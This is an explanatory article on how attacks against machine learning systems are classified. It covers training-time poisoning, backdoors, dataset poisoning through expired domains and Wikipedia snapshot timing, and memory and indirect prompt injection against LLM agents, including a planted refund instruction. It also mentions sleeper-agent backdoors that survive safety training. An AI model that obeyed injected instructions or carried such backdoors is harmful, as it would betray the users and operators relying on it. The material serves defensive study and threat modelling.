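# How attacks on machine learning systems are classified: timing, goal, knowledge, specificity and constraints

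## What a threat model says about an attack on a learning system

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on computer systems that learn from data, and of defenses against them. The attacks vary widely. A spammer misspells a few words so that a filter lets a message through. Someone uploads doctored files to a public collection, expecting a security company to train its malware detector on them. A competitor sends thousands of queries to a paid service and builds a copy of the model behind it.

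Researchers classify attacks on learning systems by describing the attacker: when they act, what they want, what they know about the system, how narrow their aim is, and what they can access and change. Security engineers call this description a threat model. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) defines it as a profile of attackers that covers their motivation and capabilities. Their group at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed the first widely used classification in 2006, and most later ones derive from it.

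### How a learning system works

A spam filter, for example, sorts email into spam and legitimate mail. Its builders start with training data, which consists of past messages, each with a label giving the correct answer. Software turns every message into a list of numbers called features. These might be a one for each dictionary word that occurs in the message and a zero for each word that doesn't. The model is a function that takes the features and returns a prediction. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. In a simple filter, these might be one weight per word, with high weights for words common in spam.

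Training means choosing the parameters. A loss function gives each prediction a penalty, zero when the prediction matches the label and larger the further off it is (the squared difference is a common choice). The learning algorithm looks for the function with the smallest total penalty over the training data, which Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, write as

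$$f^{*} = \arg\min_{f \in F} \sum_i \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ stands for the features of the $i$-th training example, $y_i$ for its label and $\ell$ for the loss. $F$ is the family of functions the designer allows, such as all linear functions.

After training, the model's parameters stay fixed and it is deployed to compute predictions for new inputs. A classifier usually returns a score for each class, often a probability, and the surrounding software acts on the scores. SpamBayes, a spam filter used as a case study in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011), compares one spam score with two thresholds and labels the message spam, legitimate or unsure. In practice, training and deployment can overlap, because filters of this kind periodically retrain on incoming mail, some of which comes from attackers.

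Developers normally judge a model by its accuracy on labelled examples held back from training. That accuracy indicates how the model will perform in deployment only if the new data come from the same distribution as the training data. This assumption is called stationarity, and an attacker has good reason to break it. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) also point out in *SoK*, a survey of the field, that accuracy is an average over likely inputs. A model can therefore score 100% and still be wrong on many inputs that almost never occur by chance but that an attacker can choose deliberately.

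Applications built on a large language model, a neural network that generates text one small piece at a time, have the same two phases, but each involves more steps. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes the usual arrangement in the current edition of its taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). A developer pre-trains the model on text from a wide range of internet sources, then fine-tunes it on smaller sets of example answers and human preferences. Another company may then build a product using the model. It writes a system prompt, which is a standing instruction to the model, such as to act as a financial assistant. It may add retrieval, which fetches documents relevant to the user's question and adds them to the model's input, and tools, which let the model's output run code or browse the web. An agent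 is an application that runs the model and its tools in a loop, feeding the result of each action back in as new input.

The instructions and the documents reach the model through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues attribute many of these applications' weaknesses to this, since anyone who can edit a document can try to insert an instruction into it (prompt injection). A threat model for such a product has to specify which of its suppliers and sources the attacker controls, a question that hardly came up for a filter reading one message from one sender.

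### Secure against whom?

We can judge whether a model is secure only after describing the attacker. Papernot and colleagues define a system's security relative to the attacker goals and capabilities it was designed to resist. Their example is a network intrusion detector, a program that flags hostile traffic. An insider may have access to the model itself, while an eavesdropper has only recordings of the traffic. A defence that works against the eavesdropper may well fail against the insider, even though the detector is the same.

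A test can easily mislead when nobody asks which attacker it represents, as an example from malware detection shows. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files and attacked it. Against a nonlinear classifier, which can draw curved boundaries between classes, their most aggressive strategy succeeded on only 0.025% of the malicious files. They suspected that the nonlinearity made the classifier robust.

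*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) reports that the attack was good enough for linear classifiers but too simple for nonlinear ones. Biggio, Roli and their co-workers designed an attack that follows the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input changes the classifier's output fastest. It evaded nonlinear classifiers, including neural networks. Šrndić and Laskov then used the same method to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable after all. Their earlier figure of 0.025% was a sound measurement of one weak attacker but gave almost no information about stronger ones.

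Apostol Vassilev of NIST proved that no finite set of guardrails on an AI system is robust against all adversarial prompts, as EIN Presswire's *NIST Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model* reported in June 2026. The proof builds on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems of 1931. It does not show how to find a prompt that works, and defenders can still make the search hard. The difficulty depends on what the attacker knows and how often the attacker can try, both of which a threat model specifies.

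### The secure-learning game

Huang and colleagues turn the description of an attacker into the rules of a game with two players. It runs in four steps.

1. The defender chooses a learning algorithm $H$, a procedure that takes a dataset and returns a trained model.
2. The attacker chooses two procedures: $A^{(train)}$ for corrupting the training data, and $A^{(eval)}$ for corrupting the data on which the model will later work. The attacker may already know $H$.
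3. The defender obtains a training set $D^{(train)}$, including whatever $A^{(train)}$ has put into it, and runs the algorithm to get a model, $f = H(D^{(train)})$.
4. New data $D^{(eval)}$ arrive, with the changes that $A^{(eval)}$ makes. For every pair $(x, y)$ in them, the evaluator compares the prediction $f(x)$ with the true label $y$.

The defender wants an algorithm whose models predict well whatever the attacker does, and the attacker wants bad predictions. The defender has to commit first, which is a deliberately pessimistic assumption. Barreno and colleagues assumed in 2006 that the learning algorithm is common knowledge, following standard security practice, and added in 2010 that they would rather overestimate an attacker than underestimate one.

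In one of their spam examples from 2010, a spammer plans to advertise with the line "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" The spammer first sends out the innocent "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" The two lines contain the same words, so a filter that only counts single words cannot tell them apart. Sending the innocent line is the spammer's $A^{(train)}$. If the filter retrains on it as legitimate mail, the new model learns to accept those words, and the advertisement gets through in step 4. The trick fails if the filter does not retrain before the campaign starts. It may also work less well for words like "Viagra", which are strong evidence of spam on their own.

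Each axis of the classification specifies part of this game. Timing determines which moves the attacker has. An attacker who acts only at deployment has no $A^{(train)}$ and can influence only $D^{(eval)}$, while one who acts at training time can also influence $f$. Goal and specificity determine which errors matter in step 4. An attacker trying to get harmful items past a filter wants false negatives, which are harmful items classed as harmless, while one trying to make the filter unusable also wants false positives. Specificity determines whether the errors must fall on a few chosen inputs or can fall on almost any input.

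In the 2010 version of the game, Barreno and colleagues expressed these preferences as a cost function $C(x, f(x), y)$, which assigns a value to each combination of input, prediction and true label. The result of the game is the total cost over the evaluation data. For an attack that aims to get one particular message through, the cost is high for a false negative on that message and low nearly everywhere else. For simplicity, they mostly assume that the attacker gains whatever the defender loses, though their argument does not depend on this assumption.

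The 2010 version also shows more clearly where the attacker's knowledge fits. The attacker's deployment procedure takes the training data and the trained model as inputs, and the setting determines how much of either the attacker can see. Constraints limit what the two procedures may do to the data. For instance, an attacker might control a small share of the training messages but not be able to choose their labels.

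The game describes privacy attacks poorly because step 4 compares predictions with true labels, and an attacker who recovers a patient's record from a medical model may leave every prediction correct. Huang and colleagues added privacy violations to the taxonomy but treated them separately, as different in kind from the other violations.

### An attack as an optimisation problem

Biggio and Roli compress the attacker's side of the game into a single expression:

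$$\mathcal{D}_c^{\star} \in \arg\max_{\mathcal{D}_c' \in \Phi(\mathcal{D}_c)} \mathcal{A}(\mathcal{D}_c', \theta)$$

$\mathcal{D}_c$ is the set of samples the attacker starts with, such as a single malicious program or a batch of emails. $\Phi(\mathcal{D}_c)$ is the set of altered versions the attacker can produce. For malware, this set is restricted because the program must still do its damage after the changes. $\mathcal{D}_c'$ is one candidate from $\Phi(\mathcal{D}_c)$, and $\theta$ is what the attacker knows. The objective $\mathcal{A}$ measures how well the candidate serves the attacker's goal, as far as the attacker can tell from $\theta$. The best attack, $\mathcal{D}_c^{\star}$, is a candidate that maximizes $\mathcal{A}$.

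The attacker's knowledge $\theta = (\mathcal{D}, \mathcal{X}, f, w)$ consists of the training data $\mathcal{D}$, the feature set $\mathcal{X}$, the learning algorithm $f$ and the trained parameters $w$. (In the game, $f$ stood for the finished model.) An attacker who lacks a component works with an estimate of it, which Biggio and Roli mark with a hat. An attacker who knows the features and the algorithm, but has to gather similar data and train a substitute model on them, has $\theta = (\hat{\mathcal{D}}, \mathcal{X}, f, \hat{w})$.

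The expression is easiest to follow for a single image at deployment time. Write $s_l(x')$ for the score that the model gives class $l$ on the altered image $x'$, and let $k$ be the true class. If any wrong answer will do, the attacker maximises

$$\max_{l \neq k} s_l(x') - s_k(x')$$

which is the score of the strongest wrong class minus the score of the right one. Suppose a road-sign classifier gives a photograph 0.7 for "stop" and 0.2 for "speed limit", its next-best guess. The objective starts at −0.5, and the attack succeeds once it rises above zero. $\Phi$ contains the images within some maximum distance $d_{max}$ of the original, with every pixel value in the valid range.

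This threat model does not require the attacker to make the smallest possible change. Szegedy and colleagues, who drew wide attention to the weakness of deep networks in 2014, looked for the smallest change that altered the prediction because they wanted to understand how the networks behave. That is a good measure of sensitivity, but Biggio and Roli consider it the wrong test of security, since a real attacker will use whatever changes $\Phi$ allows to make the model as confident as possible in the wrong answer. They seem right, because a malware author gains nothing by making fewer changes than are permitted.

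For an attack on training, the samples in $\mathcal{D}_c'$ go into the training set, and $\mathcal{A}$ measures the damage in the resulting model. This problem takes much more computation to solve, because in principle the attacker has to train a new model to evaluate each candidate. Papernot and colleagues describe attacks that do this, as well as a method by Mei and colleagues that treats the task as two nested optimisation problems, with the defender's training inside the attacker's search. The method reduces the two problems to one when the loss function is convex (bowl-shaped, with no false minima).

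The two formalisms line up as follows.

| Axis | In the game | In the optimisation form |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Whether the attacker has the move $A^{(train)}$ | Whether $\mathcal{D}_c'$ enters the training data or the deployed model |
| Goal | Which kinds of error matter | The objective $\mathcal{A}$ |
| Specificity | Which inputs and which wrong outputs matter | The objective $\mathcal{A}$ |
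| Knowledge | What the attacker's procedures take as input | $\theta$ |
| Constraints | What the procedures may do to the data | $\Phi$ |

Writing down $\Phi$ also lets testers vary it. Biggio and Roli recommend enlarging it gradually, with more distortion per image or more poisoned training points, and plotting how performance falls. In their hypothetical example, one of two classifiers is more accurate when there is no attack but loses that advantage as the attack grows stronger. Which one to deploy depends on how strong an attacker the owner expects.

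The framework was developed for classifiers, but much of it carries over to a language model application, where $\Phi$ might be the edits that an attacker can make to one web page. The attacker's objective is harder to write down for such an application, because a harmful paragraph or an unwanted purchase can't be measured as a gap between two class scores.

### From three axes to five dimensions

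Biggio and Roli date research on attacks against machine learning to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes of wording could get spam past linear filters. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues classified such attacks along three axes: whether the attack alters training (causative) or does not (exploratory), whether it violates integrity or availability, and whether it is targeted or indiscriminate. In 2010 Barreno and colleagues illustrated the eight resulting classes with spam examples, while conceding that every axis is really a spectrum.

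"The Security of Machine Learning" (2010) reports few attacks that make a learning component unavailable without touching its training, so that part of the grid was nearly empty. Its main example, flooding an inbox with bounced mail and angry replies, barely involves the learner. The paper also suggests that an attacker might exploit a slow component, for instance by sending many pictures to a spam filter that processes images. Vassilev and colleagues now list energy-latency attacks, which make a model consume excessive time or power and require only the ability to send it queries. The grid had a place for these attacks well before they were named, which is some evidence that it is useful.

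Later authors mostly added to the scheme rather than replacing it. Huang and colleagues added privacy in 2011. In 2016, Papernot and colleagues extended the scheme beyond the learning algorithm to the whole pipeline around it, from the sensor that collects an input to the action that follows the output. Biggio and Roli's 2017 framework lists the attacker's knowledge separately and distinguishes the choice of victims from the choice of wrong answer.

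NIST first published a draft taxonomy in 2019 (NIST, 2019). A new draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Oprea and Vassilev, 2023), replaced it in March 2023. The final version, published under the same title in January 2024 (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024), is still labelled "2023 edition". That version and the March 2025 edition both classify attacks by five dimensions: the type of AI system (predictive or generative), the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Specificity is no longer a dimension and appears mainly in the names of attack classes such as "targeted poisoning".

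The 2024 edition had an "abuse" category for generative systems, which the 2025 edition renamed "misuse". Vassilev explained in SC Media's *NIST releases new AI attack taxonomy with expanded GenAI section* that the new name was meant to cover a wider range of exploits and match other standards.

NIST said in March 2025 that it planned to update the taxonomy every year, but by mid-November 2026 its website listed no later edition. On 1 April 2025, NIST posted a corrected file of the 2025 report by Vassilev and colleagues, with updated author affiliations and better figure descriptions. On 3 June 2025, it announced an error on page x, where the index of attack types begins, and left the correction to a future revision.

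## When the attack happens: before, during and after training

A training-time attack changes what a model learns, as when a spammer sends the innocent "watch" line before the advertisement. In a deployment-time attack, the attacker leaves the trained model unchanged and either alters the inputs it receives or studies the answers it returns. Misspelling words in a spam message is an attack of this kind.

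This classification depends on when the attacker acts, which can be long before the harm occurs. Vassilev and colleagues point out that an attacker may start an availability attack during training, but users typically feel its effects at deployment.

The Berkeley papers called training-time attacks causative and deployment-time attacks exploratory. Many later authors write "poisoning" and "evasion" instead. The two pairs of names differ slightly in meaning, although Biggio and Roli treat them as equivalent. Huang and colleagues count any attack that does not interfere with training as exploratory, including probing a detector to learn about its training data, which is not evasion. A causative attacker can alter the training data and, in Biggio and Roli's account, the test data too.

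Attackers seldom need to break into a system to poison its training data. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* observes that attackers usually cannot alter an existing training database but may well be able to supply new data. It gives the example of defenders who collect malware samples from web repositories and honeypots (decoy machines that attract attacks). A malware author can add to this collection just by releasing malware.

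### A language model from data collection to use

What an attacker can alter in a language model changes from one stage of its life to the next.

During data collection, the developer's crawler (a program that downloads web pages) copies text from a huge number of sites. Anyone who can publish on one of these sites, or take over an abandoned one, can add text for the crawler to copy. The attacker cannot guarantee that the developer will keep this text, because filters discard much of what the crawler collects.

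Outsiders have fewer ways to interfere once pre-training starts, because the data are largely fixed by then and further interference requires access to the code or the machines. Vassilev and colleagues list control of source code as a separate capability. It covers tampering with a third-party library, or even with the random number generator that training relies on.

The developer may collect fine-tuning examples from many people. A malicious contributor could write examples that pair a particular phrase with a bad answer, so that the finished model produces useless summaries whenever the phrase appears.

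In preference training, people compare answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which they would prefer. The developer then adjusts the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. An attacker among the people doing the comparing can corrupt the reward model and, through it, the language model. Vassilev and colleagues cite one such attack that plants a universal jailbreak, a word that gets the model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse.

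At release, the developer either publishes the model's parameters or keeps them on its own servers and sells access. Anyone can modify published parameters and offer the altered copy to others. Fine-tuning that copy may not remove a backdoor planted in it, since researchers have built backdoors that persist through both fine-tuning and additional safety training. An attacker can also fine-tune a private copy until it stops refusing harmful requests.

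Once a model is in use, an attacker can write prompts as an ordinary user, or edit a web page or document that the application will fetch (indirect prompt injection). Neither method changes the model's parameters.

### Data poisoning and model poisoning

In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or modifies training examples and relies on the learning algorithm to turn them into the wrong parameters. Model poisoning means changing the model itself. Vassilev and colleagues class both as training-time attacks, but someone who edits a published model acts after its developer has finished training, so it is more accurate to define poisoning as corruption before the model is used.

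Most research on model poisoning concerns federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model. Each participant uses its own data to compute an update to the parameters and sends only that update to a central server, which combines the updates from all participants. A malicious participant can send any update. The server can try to exclude updates that look unusual, but attackers have evaded this by adding a constraint to their optimisation problem that makes the malicious update look ordinary. Most backdoors planted this way fade if the attacker's participants stop taking part regularly.

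The timing of an attack affects which defences work. Checking every training example does not protect a company from a poisoned model that it downloads. A checksum can prove that a model file is exactly what the developer published, but it gives no protection if the developer trained the model on poisoned data.

### Why backdoors need two moments

Gu and colleagues demonstrated the first backdoor poisoning attack in 2017. They added a small patch to some training images and changed those images' labels to a class they chose. The classifier learned to associate the patch with that class and then assigned any image with the patch to it. Other researchers have since used physical objects such as sunglasses and earrings as triggers against face recognition.

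A backdoor attacker has to poison the model during training and then add the trigger to an input at test time. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so a test on clean data won't reveal the backdoor. The trigger also has no effect on a model that hasn't been poisoned. Vassilev and colleagues call backdoors the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and testing data. In targeted poisoning, by contrast, the attacker picks an input in advance, such as one particular photograph, and poisons the training data so that the model gets it wrong, without needing to alter the photograph.

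This claim fits image classifiers better than language models. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, describes work by Hubinger and colleagues in which the trigger could be as simple as the year in the current date. Nobody has to insert that trigger, because the date changes on its own. An attacker who chose a company's name as the trigger could likewise wait for customers to type it. The backdoor is still planted and triggered at different times, but the attacker only needs to be present when planting it.

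### When a detector keeps retraining

Retraining makes the two phases harder to separate. Huang and colleagues describe a case in which it lets an attacker carry an advantage from one round of training to the next, based on experiments in *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009).

The target was a detector for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a network with traffic. It monitored Abilene, a backbone network, by recording the volume of traffic on each link, giving a list of 54 numbers for every time interval. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few directions in which these lists vary most, and the detector treats the space spanned by those directions as normal. For each new measurement it calculates how much lies outside that space. If $x$ is the measurement, with the average traffic subtracted, and $P$ is the projection onto the normal subspace, the detector raises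 an alarm when

$$\lVert (I - P)\,x \rVert^2 > \text{threshold}$$

Suppose a flood of size $\delta$ travels along a route, and let $a$ be the vector that has a one for every link on the route and a zero elsewhere. The flood adds $\delta a$ to the measurement, which adds $\delta (I-P)a$ to the part outside the normal subspace. The flood is detectable only to the extent that $a$ lies outside that subspace.

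The attacker tilts the subspace towards $a$ in advance. PCA chooses its directions only by variance, so the attacker sends extra traffic, called chaff, along the chosen route while the detector is collecting training data. The amount of chaff has to vary, since adding a constant amount would not change the variance. After retraining, the subspace lies closer to $a$, so $(I-P)a$ is smaller and the same flood is harder to detect.

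Huang and colleagues compare three attackers:

- The uninformed attacker knows nothing about the traffic and adds chaff at random.
- The locally informed attacker has compromised the link where the chaff enters, and can see the current volume there.
- The globally informed attacker knows the traffic on every link, including future traffic. Nobody could have this knowledge, but the case shows how far the method could go.

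All of them can only add traffic. They cannot delay or discard anyone else's, and they do not falsify the volume reports the detector reads.

Without poisoning, the detector missed 3.67% of the denial-of-service attacks. It missed 28% when a locally informed attacker added enough chaff in a single training week to raise average link traffic by 10%. Here too the attacker acts at two times, but the eventual attack is an ordinary flood with no trigger, which the detector is more likely to miss because its training data was poisoned.

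A sudden 10% rise might attract attention, so the researchers also tested a gradual version, which they named Boiling Frog. Each week they retrained the detector on the previous week's traffic, excluding anything the current detector had flagged. The attacker began with a little chaff and multiplied the amount by a fixed factor each week. By the tenth week, a factor of 1.15 produces about three and a half times as much chaff as in the first week, while a factor of 1.01 produces 9% more. Factors of 1.05 and 1.15 raised the miss rate significantly within a few weeks. Slower schedules took many weeks to raise it as much but were harder to notice.

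The attack exploits the cleaning step, which seems like a sensible precaution. Each week's detector filters the data used to train the next one. When a small amount of chaff passes, the subspace shifts slightly, and the new detector accepts slightly more the following week. Every measurement is deployment data for one model and training data for the next, so the chaff doesn't fit neatly into either phase.

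One remedy is never to discard old data. For a simpler anomaly detector, which treats everything inside a sphere as normal, the number of points an attacker must control then grows exponentially with the distance they want to move the sphere. But the detector also adapts more slowly to legitimate changes in the data. Rubinstein and colleagues' Antidote defence instead chooses directions by the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that a few extreme values hardly affect. This substantially reduced the effect of the chaff.

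Vassilev and colleagues list three real poisoning incidents. In 2016, users corrupted Microsoft's Tay chatbot in less than 24 hours. Other attackers sent mass mailings to mislead Gmail's spam filter, and others submitted doctored ransomware samples to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. All three attacks began after release and relied on the system continuing to learn.

### Between indexing a page and downloading it

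Developers of large models don't usually retrain every week, but their data have a different timing problem. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that many image datasets are published as lists of web addresses and captions, without the images, for reasons of cost, privacy and copyright. Everyone who wants the dataset downloads the images themselves, perhaps years later, when an address may no longer lead to the same image.

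Their first attack, split-view poisoning, uses expired domain names. When a website's owner stops paying for its domain name, anyone can buy it and serve new pictures at the old addresses. The attacker cannot change the captions but can choose domains whose captions suit the attack. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, which has about 400 million images. $1,000 would have bought at least 0.05% of it, and 0.61% of FaceScrub, an older and much smaller collection of faces.

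New datasets are vulnerable too. Carlini and colleagues checked COYO-700M on the day of its release and found that 0.1% of its images were listed at domains that had already expired and could be bought for less than $1,000 in total. Collecting the dataset had taken nearly a year, long enough for some of the first domains to expire.

People do still download these lists. The researchers bought six domains from each of ten datasets, served no images, and logged the requests. They identified more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. To see whether it would matter, they replaced 1,000 images in a private copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The model then assigned a chosen picture to the wrong class in 60% of trials. (How much poison an attacker needs is a separate question from how to get it in.)

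The second attack, frontrunning, needs only a few minutes of control. Wikipedia's editors revert most vandalism quickly, but developers train on periodic snapshots of the site, and a snapshot preserves whatever was on the page at that moment. English Wikipedia published two snapshots a month, with software working through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. An attacker could therefore estimate when it would reach article $i$ from the previous run:

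$$t_i \approx t_0 + (t_{i,\text{prev}} - t_{0,\text{prev}})$$

where $t_0$ is the time the snapshot starts. Most predictions were within about 30 minutes. Combining this with the time editors took to revert edits, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get malicious text into 6.5% of articles. They made no edits to test this, and they expected limits on editing and bans to keep a real attacker well below that figure.

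They also looked for signs that someone had already carried out the split-view attack, searching two datasets for domains with both new owners and new images. They found only a domain speculator showing advertisements.

After the researchers contacted the maintainers, six datasets began publishing a cryptographic hash for each image, a short value computed from the file that changes if the file changes at all. A downloader that checks the hashes will reject a substituted image, but it will also reject one that has only been resized. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. Requiring matching hashes therefore removes about two-thirds of the dataset, which probably explains some of the reluctance to adopt hashes. Three large datasets that appeared in 2023, after the paper's first release, had none.

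Attackers may not need to buy anything. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied poison in the comment sections of other people's websites. They broke the chance that a planted comment reaches the training data into three factors and estimated each from a sample of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies most pre-training text:

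$$P(\text{include}) = 0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.13\%$$

The three factors are the share of pages with a detectable comment system, the share of comments that survive conversion to plain text, and the share of pages that pass the developer's filters. Graf and colleagues compare the result with Wikipedia, which makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent training corpus.

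That comparison assumes that the attacker comments on every page that allows it and that every detected comment system is open to them. But for smaller attacks, 0.13% understates the danger because it counts pages without comments, which an attacker would skip. Without those pages, the remaining two factors give a planted comment roughly a 4% chance of getting through.

The researchers simulated the planting rather than spamming real sites, then trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text with a small share of poison favouring one company over a rival. The models came to prefer that company. Fine-tuning on clean data weakened the effect, especially in larger models. About 40% of the effect remained at 65 million parameters, and less than 15% at 709 million. This trend is encouraging, but these models are tiny by current standards, so it may not hold at full scale.

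### Systems that remember

Retraining is a form of training, but an agent with long-term memory can change its behaviour from one session to the next without any change to its parameters.

In a hypothetical example from Chu, a customer sends a support agent a complaint about a missing refund and attaches a PDF. The PDF contains an instruction, in microscopic text, to memorise that a certain user's refunds above 500 dollars should be approved without verification. The agent replies normally and stores the instruction in its notes. Six weeks later, it retrieves the note while handling another request. It then approves a fraudulent refund of 2,000 dollars, and the logs of both sessions look routine.

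By the usual definition, this is a deployment-time attack because no training takes place. But it works like poisoning, because the attacker corrupts stored information that the system's later behaviour depends on. Its two steps also resemble planting and triggering a backdoor. Whether it counts as $A^{(train)}$ or $A^{(eval)}$ in the secure-learning game depends on whether the defender regards the memory as part of the model or part of its input, which the game does not specify.

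Chu proposes classifying attacks on agents by the gap between installing the payload and its harmful effect. The last column shows how often each class came up in a survey of 116 papers, some of which are counted more than once.

| Class | Gap between installation and harm | Example | Times assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1, instantaneous | None: both occur in one call to the model | A jailbreak prompt | 63 |
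| T2, session-persistent | Ends within the same session | Text that redirects a plan already under way | 42 |
| T3, cross-session | Spans at least one session boundary, through stored memory | The refund instruction | 21 |
| T4a, drift | Open-ended, with no single payload | Memory that slowly fills with biased material | 18 (all of T4) |
| T4b, dormant | Lasts until a trigger occurs, if it ever does | A backdoor in the model's parameters | Included above |

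The counts are approximate, since Chu did all the coding alone and claims no accuracy finer than plus or minus one paper per cell.

T3 is a useful addition because it separates the refund attack from an ordinary prompt injection. It also shows why defenders need to look across sessions, since a monitor that examines one session at a time will never have both halves of the attack. T4 is less clearly defined. Chu defines T4b partly by whether the payload is in parameters or training data, so a backdoor that activates an hour after deployment belongs to T4b, while a memory entry that stays dormant for a year belongs to T3. Drift may involve no attacker, in which case it is a reliability problem rather than an attack. The scheme works best as a subdivision of deployment-time attacks, with T4b as another name for much of what earlier authors called poisoning.

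The word "poisoning" now also covers attacks that leave nothing lasting stored in the system. *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) uses the term "indirect data poisoning" for doctored datasets that research agents find in public repositories and analyse during a task. The attack worked on frontier agents across five topics. Despite its name, it is a deployment-time attack, because no model trains on the data.

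*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) measures memory attacks with two rates. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that write the malicious instruction into memory. The retrieval success rate is the share of those successful writes that influence a later session. Multiplying the two gives the chance that an attempt works from start to finish, so rates of 90% and 50% would give 45%.

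*Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports planting the intended memory in 24 of 25 cases in both ChatGPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The memory's later effect depended heavily on the subject of the conversation. Attacks on what the model tells the user succeeded from start to finish 41.0% to 73.9% of the time when the later request was close to the attacker's goal, and at most 1% of the time when it was not. A planted memory about refunds, for example, is unlikely to have an effect unless the user asks about refunds.

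Chu's search, which ended in April 2026, found no benchmark for T3 or T4 attacks. The T4 claim was already doubtful, since the same survey describes BackdoorLLM as a benchmark covering eight backdoor strategies. The T3 claim is now out of date, because *MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents without defences and measured corruption rates between about 55% and 67%. Memories stored as intact passages were the most vulnerable. Memories broken into separate facts were less vulnerable, apparently because splitting a malicious entry dilutes it. Text that arrived through tools or other agents did more damage than text typed by the user.

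*MemoryDojo* (2026) plants the poison in an agent's first session and tracks the later ones. It uses "retrieval" more literally than *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* does, counting how often memory returns the poison, whether or not the agent acts on it. With the memory system Letta and the model GLM-5.3-Flash, memory returned the poison every time, but the attacker's objective succeeded in only 15.09% of cases. With GPT-5.6-Luna, memory returned the poison less often (72.21% of the time), but the objective succeeded more often (46.26%).

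## What the attacker wants: integrity, availability, privacy and misuse

A tester must decide what the attacker was trying to do before judging whether an attack worked. Researchers sort attackers' aims into integrity, availability and privacy violations, a scheme adapted from computer security. NIST's taxonomy adds misuse enablement for generative models. The names have stayed fairly stable, but the definitions have shifted enough that the same attack can fall under different goals in different papers.

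### How the definitions moved

In 2006, Barreno and colleagues defined an integrity attack on an intrusion detector as one that makes it class an intrusion as normal (a false negative). They defined an availability attack more broadly, as one that causes so many errors, both false negatives and false positives, that the system becomes effectively unusable. In 2010, Barreno and colleagues narrowed availability attacks to denial of service, usually through false positives. Huang and colleagues restored both kinds of error to the definition in 2011, although their explanation mentions only false positives. The difference is small for a spam filter, since false positives are what block legitimate mail.

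Defining integrity by false negatives causes more trouble because it assumes that one class is harmful, which is not true of a road-sign classifier. Biggio and Roli's definition avoids this problem because it depends on whether the system still works for everybody else. They define an integrity violation as one that evades detection without compromising normal operation, and an availability violation as one that compromises functions legitimate users rely on.

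Vassilev and colleagues define an integrity violation as interference that makes a system perform badly against its intended objectives and produce the output the attacker wants. An availability violation disrupts other people's timely and reliable access to the system. An attack that makes answers arrive too late therefore counts, even if every answer is correct.

The same attack can be classified under different goals, depending on the definitions used. In one attack on the spam filter SpamBayes, the attacker guesses some of the words in a particular legitimate email, such as a competitor's incoming order, and sends spam containing them. After retraining, the filter blocks the order when it arrives. Huang and colleagues class this as an availability attack because it blocks legitimate mail. Vassilev and colleagues list targeted poisoning, which describes the same method, under integrity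 only. Both choices are defensible, but it isn't safe to compare counts of "availability attacks" from different papers.

### Integrity: how often the system is wrong

The usual measure of an integrity attack is the error rate on the inputs the attacker cares about. For the poisoned Abilene detector, this was the share of floods it missed.

Biggio and Roli give the example of the vision system of a humanoid robot called iCub, which recognises 28 objects. They and their co-workers altered photographs so that the classifier would mistake one object for another, such as a bottle of laundry detergent for a cup. They plotted its accuracy against the amount of change they allowed. A defence in one version of the classifier rejected any image whose internal representation (the list of numbers the network computes from it) was far from those of the training images. This worked against small changes,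 so a test at one small setting would have made the defence look sound. Larger changes made the detergent's representation indistinguishable from a cup's, although the picture still looked nothing like a cup.

### Availability: errors, delay and energy

Some availability attacks also work by causing errors. In Huang and colleagues' dictionary attack, the attacker sends messages containing a huge list of words, perhaps the entire vocabulary of the victim's language. The SpamBayes filter trains on these messages as spam, raises the spam score of every word on the list, and starts blocking ordinary mail. The researchers began with 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and gradually raised the attacker's share of the training set to 10%. Even a small share made the filter misclassify a large percentage of legitimate mail.

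An attacker may make a spam filter block real mail only as a way to deliver spam. Huang and colleagues expect that a user whose filter keeps hiding real messages will turn it off and then see the spammer's advertisements. This availability violation serves the same goal as misspelling words to get past the filter.

Energy-latency attacks make a model slow or expensive to run. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* that such an attack may leave every prediction unchanged, so a monitor that checks only accuracy can miss it. Unlike ordinary flooding, which relies on a large number of requests, the attack needs only one request of normal size if that request makes the model do far more work than usual.

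An attacker can slow a system down because the amount of computation often depends on the content of the input. An object detector in a car, for example, proposes many overlapping boxes around objects. A later step, non-maximum suppression, compares the boxes and discards duplicates. Its running time grows roughly with the square of the number of boxes, so an attacker can slow it down by altering the image until the detector proposes thousands of boxes where there are no objects.

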